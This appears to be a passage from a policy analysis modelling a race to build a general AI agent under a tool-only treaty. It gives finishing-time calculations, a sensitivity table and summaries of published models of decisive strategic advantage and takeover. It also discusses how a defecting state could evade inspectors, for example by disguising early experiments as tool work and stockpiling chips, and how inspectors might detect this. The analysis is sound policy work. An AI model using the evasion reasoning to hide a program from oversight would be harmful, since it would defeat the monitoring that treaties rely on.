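A follower's researchers can also speed up their work with AI. GLM-5.2 is roughly as good as the model their American counterparts had six months earlier, and they can run it on their own chips, where no foreign company can limit what they do with it or cut them off.

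Tests of individual tools suggest that such models are good enough to be useful. On Karpathy's training task, the small open model Qwen3.5-27B achieved about 70% of the improvement that Claude Opus 4.6 did. Kimi K2.6 roughly matched Opus 4.8 on the harder kernel-writing tasks in *KernelBench-Verified*. Such models may be weaker at selecting experiments, because the best models' skill at it has been doubling every three months. At that rate, a seven-month lag would mean a fivefold difference in skill, though a follower could use human experts instead.

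Leading companies also keep some of their advantage by limiting access, as Anthropic does with the public version of Claude Fable 5. Their own staff get new models first. Anthropic's researchers were using Mythos Preview in March 2026, before the company announced it in April. A rival that relies on the public versions of American models therefore has weaker tools and gets them later.

Compute widens this difference, because research agents need chips too. A company with ten times as much compute can run many more research agents, and better ones. In April, Epoch AI thought the benefit was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. CFR suggests that American companies' use of AI in development may already be widening the gap.

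The lag in months doesn't clearly show this so far, because the September and October figures are close to the seven-month average since 2023. But if leading companies now improve their models twice as fast as before, a seven-month lag represents twice as much progress.

### Cheaper training helps both sides

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects of better software in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). The *access effect* is that cheaper training lets more actors, including states, reach a given level of performance. The *performance effect* is that each actor can train a better model with the compute it already has, so the actor with the most compute still tends to reach new abilities first.

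Suppose a general agent would take 10^27 calculations to train with today's methods. The leader has enough compute for 10^26 and the defector for 10^25, and both learn of every software improvement immediately. When software becomes ten times as efficient, the leader can build the agent, but the defector needs another tenfold improvement. With compute fixed on both sides, that takes 25 months if efficiency triples each year and 12 months if it grows tenfold.

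If both sides also quadruple their training compute every year, the wait falls to 11 or 7.5 months. That growth rate is close to the trend for frontier models in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chinese models have actually been about 7.5 months behind, so a tenfold shortage of compute could explain most of their lag, even if they copied new methods almost immediately.

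The access effect can be fast. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. If only the leader can reach a certain level of ability when a treaty is signed, several states may be able to reach it a few years later.

If the two states have equal compute, the defector waits only as long as copying takes. If the defector has more, it could reach a general agent first despite worse tools. It might not need to buy new chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to other work, such as recommending posts and advertisements. A government could redirect some of the chips in its territory, although the data centres might need faster networks before they could train a large model.

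These shares could change quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the total and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. A tool-only agreement would probably slow this concentration, because companies could no longer use as much compute to train and serve increasingly general models.

### What a tool-only agreement would change

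Under a tool-only agreement, the leader has no general agent for anyone to distil or steal. A defector could copy a chip-layout tool perfectly and still have to build the base model, practice environments and scaffolding itself. If the agreement is loose enough to allow tools that contain a general-purpose model, however, the defector can distil that model or steal its weights, and would then have the most expensive part of an agent.

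Open-weight models released before the agreement would remain available, because nobody can recall a file that people all over the world have downloaded. Both states would therefore start from at least the best open model at the time of signing. That leaves each state with less work to do, so there is less for the leader's tools to speed up.

The tools themselves would probably spread widely. Companies would want to sell them, and a permitted coding assistant or kernel optimiser would be useful to customers who aren't building general agents. A state planning to break the agreement could buy the same tools. It could also read published research on them, unless the agreement restricted that research, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would.

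If the leader sells its current tools without restrictions, it gets almost no speed advantage from them. If it sells only the previous generation, it keeps some advantage. The leader's software progress would be 1.1 to 1.6 times as fast as the defector's if it had coding agents one generation newer, a private model that chooses experiments well, and slightly better kernels. The earlier upper limit was 1.8. With strictly narrow tools, the advantage would be close to zero, because good tuners and kernel libraries are free and older code-completion tools are easy to get.

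Hiring would become more important relative to distillation. Fewer people would have recent experience training general-purpose models, so each would be worth more to a secret program. An inspector who kept track of these specialists might get early warning of a defection.

Copying can also help the leader once the defector starts, because the defector is then ahead in general agents and the leader could try to hire its staff or steal its work. If the defector announces a success, the leader learns that the goal is achievable and perhaps roughly how. But the defector has good reason to keep quiet, and an agent that outsiders can't use is hard to distil.

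The leader can stop selling tools as soon as it discovers the program. Tools that run on the seller's computers then stop working for the defector, while downloaded ones keep working but get no updates. A defector that expects to lose access would switch to downloaded tools before it starts, even if those tools are a few months behind.

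## Working out who gets there first

A short calculation can combine the leader's tools, the defector's copying and the head start. Counting from the day the defector starts, each state has

finishing time = delay before starting + unassisted work ÷ research speed-up.

Unassisted work is the time a state would need to build a general agent without help from AI. The research speed-up is how many times faster the state works with its AI tools.

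The inputs below are illustrative, since nobody knows how much work a general agent would take. Suppose the defector needs four years of unassisted work, and its tools make it 1.3 times as fast. It finishes after

48 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 36.9 months.

The leader needs only three years of work, because its tools already contain a general-purpose model and some of its staff have trained large ones. Its tools make it 1.8 times as fast, but it starts a year late. It finishes after

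12 + 36 ÷ 1.8 = 32 months.

The leader wins by about five months, but it would lose if it started more than about 17 months after the defector. Both speed-ups fall within the range estimated earlier for an agreement that lets tools contain general-purpose models.

The leader needs both of its advantages to win. If its tools were no better than the defector's, it would finish after 39.7 months and lose by almost three months. If it had the better tools but also needed four years of work, it would finish after 38.7 months and lose by almost two months.

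The formula assumes that tools speed up all the work, which is too simple. If each state's total included six months of training runs that no tool could shorten, the leader's margin would fall from 4.9 months to 3.6.

### Changing one input at a time

In the table, everything not mentioned stays as in the base case. All times are in months from the day the defector starts.

| Change | Defector finishes | Leader finishes | Who is first |
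|---|---|---|---|
| None (base case) | 36.9 | 32.0 | Leader by 4.9 |
| Leader starts after 6 months | 36.9 | 26.0 | Leader by 10.9 |
| Leader starts after 24 months | 36.9 | 44.0 | Defector by 7.1 |
| Copied tools make the defector 1.6 times as fast | 30.0 | 32.0 | Defector by 2.0 |
| Defector has half the experiment compute | 50.4 | 32.0 | Leader by 18.4 |
| Leader has half the experiment compute | 36.9 | 39.3 | Defector by 2.4 |
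| Strict agreement slows only the leader, to 1.08 | 36.9 | 45.3 | Defector by 8.4 |
| Strict agreement slows both, to 1.08 | 44.4 | 45.3 | Defector by 0.9 |
| Both need half as much work | 18.5 | 22.0 | Defector by 3.5 |
| Gains compound for the leader only | 36.9 | 27.2 | Leader by 9.7 |
| Gains compound for both | 25.4 | 27.2 | Defector by 1.8 |

Partial copying can change the winner. The two states tie if the defector works 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI, even though the leader's tools are still clearly better at that point.

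The compute rows use Greenblatt's rule, under which a state with half the experiment compute makes progress at 73% of its former speed. This slowdown outweighs the benefit of copying, since a defector with copied tools but half the compute would finish after 41 months, nine months behind the leader. With a tenth of the compute and no copied tools, it would need almost nine years. The rule is a guess, and it is less reliable when applied to a tenfold shortage. But Epoch AI also concludes that compute is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier.

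A strict agreement could slow the leader more than the defector. The defector is already breaking the rules, so it can use forbidden coding agents in its secret program. The leader can use them too once it joins the race, but if they made it only 1.3 times as fast, it would still lose by almost three months. A strict agreement might also leave the leader without a general-purpose model to build on. If the leader then had as much work to do as the defector and no better tools, it would lose by a full year, because it started a year later.

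In the last two rows, the work consists of pieces that would each take six months without AI, and each piece takes 11% less time than the one before, the same rate as in the earlier example of self-sustaining acceleration. The leader's margin doubles if only its gains compound. If both states' gains compound, the defector wins, because the work gets shorter for both while the leader's delay stays at 12 months.

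The same thing happens with any change that helps both sides equally. The longest delay the leader can afford is

48 ÷ 1.3 − 36 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 16.9 months.

If both states become twice as fast, or both need half as much work, the limit falls to 8.5 months. As in Gan's model, an agreement that lasts for years could therefore become riskier for the leading state, even if that state keeps its lead in tools.

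A large gap in compute matters most. If the two states have similar compute, the most important input is the leader's delay as a share of the whole project. The longer the project, the more time better tools save and the less a head start matters.

### Published race models

*Racing to the Precipice* is an early formal model of an AI race, and it deals mainly with safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) give each team a fixed capability and let it choose a level of safety from 0 to 1. The level is also the team's chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. The winner is the team with the highest score, where

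score = capability − safety.

Caution costs points, so a team with a bigger lead can afford more of it. If every team knows how capable the others are, the front team chooses

safety = lead ÷ enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. Enmity is 0 if a team doesn't mind a rival succeeding and 1 if it considers that as bad as a disaster. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the front team chooses a safety level of 0.2 and so accepts an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to one half, the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

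The model also implies that more information can raise the chance of disaster. For two teams with full enmity, whose capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance is 50% if neither team knows any capability, including its own, and 67% if both teams know both capabilities. Treaty inspections could have a similar effect once a race has started, by showing both states how close it is. Inspections can also stop a secret race from starting, but the model doesn't cover this because every team in it is already racing.

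The philosopher Nick Bostrom treats copying as central. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he argues that if everyone has the same code and ideas, the main remaining differences are in compute and data. The table of variations fits this argument well.

Bostrom also considers a case in which making an AI system safe takes six months after everything else works. The leader in the base case has 4.9 months to spare, so it would have to cut that work short or finish second. If it had started three months earlier, it could have done the work and still won by almost two months.

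In Gan's model, the follower improves through its own research and through knowledge that spreads from the leader. The leader keeps its lead only if it stays ahead all the way to the final milestone. A leader in tools could be behind for part of the race and still win. In the base case, the tool leader trails the defector in share of work completed until about month 26 but finishes first, so someone comparing the two programs after two years would probably pick the wrong winner.

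### Winning by a few months

Winning by five months may not matter much, because the defector has done 87% of its own work when the leader finishes and will soon have a general agent too. How much it matters depends on how fast AI improves after the first agent exists.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) summarises the argument. Leading technology projects have sometimes been a few months to a few years ahead of their nearest rivals. If AI progress keeps accelerating, a project that begins accelerating shortly after the leader could still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence.

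In the same post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replies that new technologies usually spread before a small group can dominate with them. A team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. This is a good objection to the idea that a company could take over the world by itself. It is weaker when a large state has the lead, because a state starts with far more resources.

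In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, thought a lead could be decisive even without a sudden jump. He considered leads of 0.3 to 3 years in a world where AI makes technology grow 10 to 100 times as fast. At ten times the usual pace, a three-year lead covers 30 years of ordinary progress, and the base case's five-month lead covers about four years. The leader has to keep its innovations secret, so the argument fails if secrets leak ten times as fast too. Kokotajlo later admitted, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, that one of the key arguments had an important flaw.

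More recently, Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that AI systems that improve their successors would widen a small lead and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Chan and colleagues add that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), from the US policy research organisation RAND, has the most detailed simulations. It models a leader and a follower that already use advanced AI in their economies. The technology gap shrinks as knowledge spreads, but it grows if better AI helps the leader improve its AI further. Sytsma gave the leader an advantage lasting 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and drew the other inputs at random from wide ranges.

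The leader and follower returned to equality in only about a fifth of the simulations, whether the advantage lasted three months or two years. A longer advantage mostly made extreme outcomes more common. With fast investment, the share of simulations in which the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years rose from 46% to 62%. In 96% of these extreme cases, AI progress reinforced itself.

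These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on Sytsma's assumptions. He drew the strength of self-reinforcement evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five in eight simulations. The simulations are useful for comparing the two kinds of progress. Once the leader was five times as rich, strong efforts to limit its technology and hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12% of the self-reinforcing cases, compared with 93% of the others.

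So a five-month win matters a lot if progress becomes self-reinforcing soon after the first general agent, and probably not much otherwise. The models also make very different assumptions about how a lead arises and lasts:

| Source | Research tools | Secrecy | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | None; capability is fixed | Teams may or may not know each other's capability | None |
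| Bostrom | Not treated separately | Helps the front team keep its lead | Possible, but takes time |
| Kokotajlo | AI speeds up technology in general | The leader hoards its innovations | Leaks must not speed up too much |
| Gan | Research speeds up as AI improves | A country may advance secretly | Knowledge spreads to the follower |
| Sytsma | Better AI may speed up AI progress | Not modelled | Closes the gap in some simulations |

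None of them compares a state that has better narrow tools with one that has a head start on a general agent, so they are more useful for judging what a lead is worth than for predicting who gets it.

### Noticing and hesitating

The leader's delay is the time it takes the leader to notice the program, confirm what it is, decide to respond, and get its own program running. In the base case, these steps might take seven months, one month, one month and three months, respectively.

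Noticing could easily take longer. Grace, summarizing Bostrom, writes that governments can watch very large projects fairly easily but may miss small ones designed to be secret. A general-agent program today would need a lot of chips, so it would be unlikely to stay small. But it could start small and go unnoticed at first, because many of its early experiments would look like legal work on tools.

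Inspectors who relied on spotting huge training runs would detect a defector too late. If the defector did its large runs in the last six months, the first would begin around month 31, but the leader has to start by month 17 to win. Inspectors would need to catch the preparations, such as hiring, building practice environments and moving chips.

Even with good evidence, the leader may hesitate, because responding in kind would end the agreement and the evidence could still be wrong. The leader's own companies and scientists might also dispute that the rival's research is dangerous. If the leader noticed after seven months, it would have just under ten months to confirm the evidence, make a decision and start work. That is more time than most emergencies allow, but a divided government would still have to move quickly.

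However, the leader doesn't have to race at once. Suppose it persuades chip suppliers to cut off the defector after 12 months, and this halves the defector's experiment compute from then on. By then the defector has done 15.6 months' worth of work. The remaining 32.4 months' worth now takes 34 months, so it finishes after 46 months instead of 37. The leader could start as late as month 26 and still win. A defector that expected this would stockpile chips first, which would give inspectors another sign to look for.

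The leader could also prepare a response while the agreement holds, by reserving chips and deciding who would run the program. This would cut its delay by several months, but other states might see it as the start of a violation.

### When a fast leader alarms the others

If the leader secretly broke the agreement in the base case, it could have a general agent in 20 months. A rival that noticed after a year would have eight months left to do work that takes it 37 months, so it could not win by responding. To finish first, it would have to start at least 17 months before the leader.

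This could give a frightened state a reason to defect early. Put the value of winning the race at 1, of losing it at 0, and of a lasting agreement at v. Let q be the state's chance of winning if it defects, and p the chance that the leader will break the agreement and win if it doesn't. Defecting is worthwhile if

q > (1 − p) × v.

Suppose a lasting agreement is worth 0.8. If the leader converts its tools slowly, the rival might have a 50% chance of winning by defecting and see a 10% chance that the leader will break out. Keeping the agreement is then worth 0.72, compared with 0.5 for defecting, so the rival keeps it. If the leader can convert quickly, the rival's chance of winning might fall to 20%. It would then defect only if it thought the leader was more than 75% likely to break out and win.

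On these numbers, quick conversion makes cheating less attractive unless the rival deeply distrusts the leader. But a state that expects to lose the race can still try to stop the leader by sabotage or force, which might work even if its own program is far behind. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could push rivals to take or threaten such action before it is too late.

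Sharing tools with the rival would reduce its fear but also speed up its research, and at 1.6 times its unassisted speed it would win the race in the base case. Closer inspection of the leader seems better, because it reduces the rival's fear without making it faster. Another option is to put physical limits on the leader's data centres, such as slow network cables. If these add three months to the leader's conversion, other states get three more months to notice a breakout, but the leader would also respond more slowly to a cheat, cutting its five-month margin to two.
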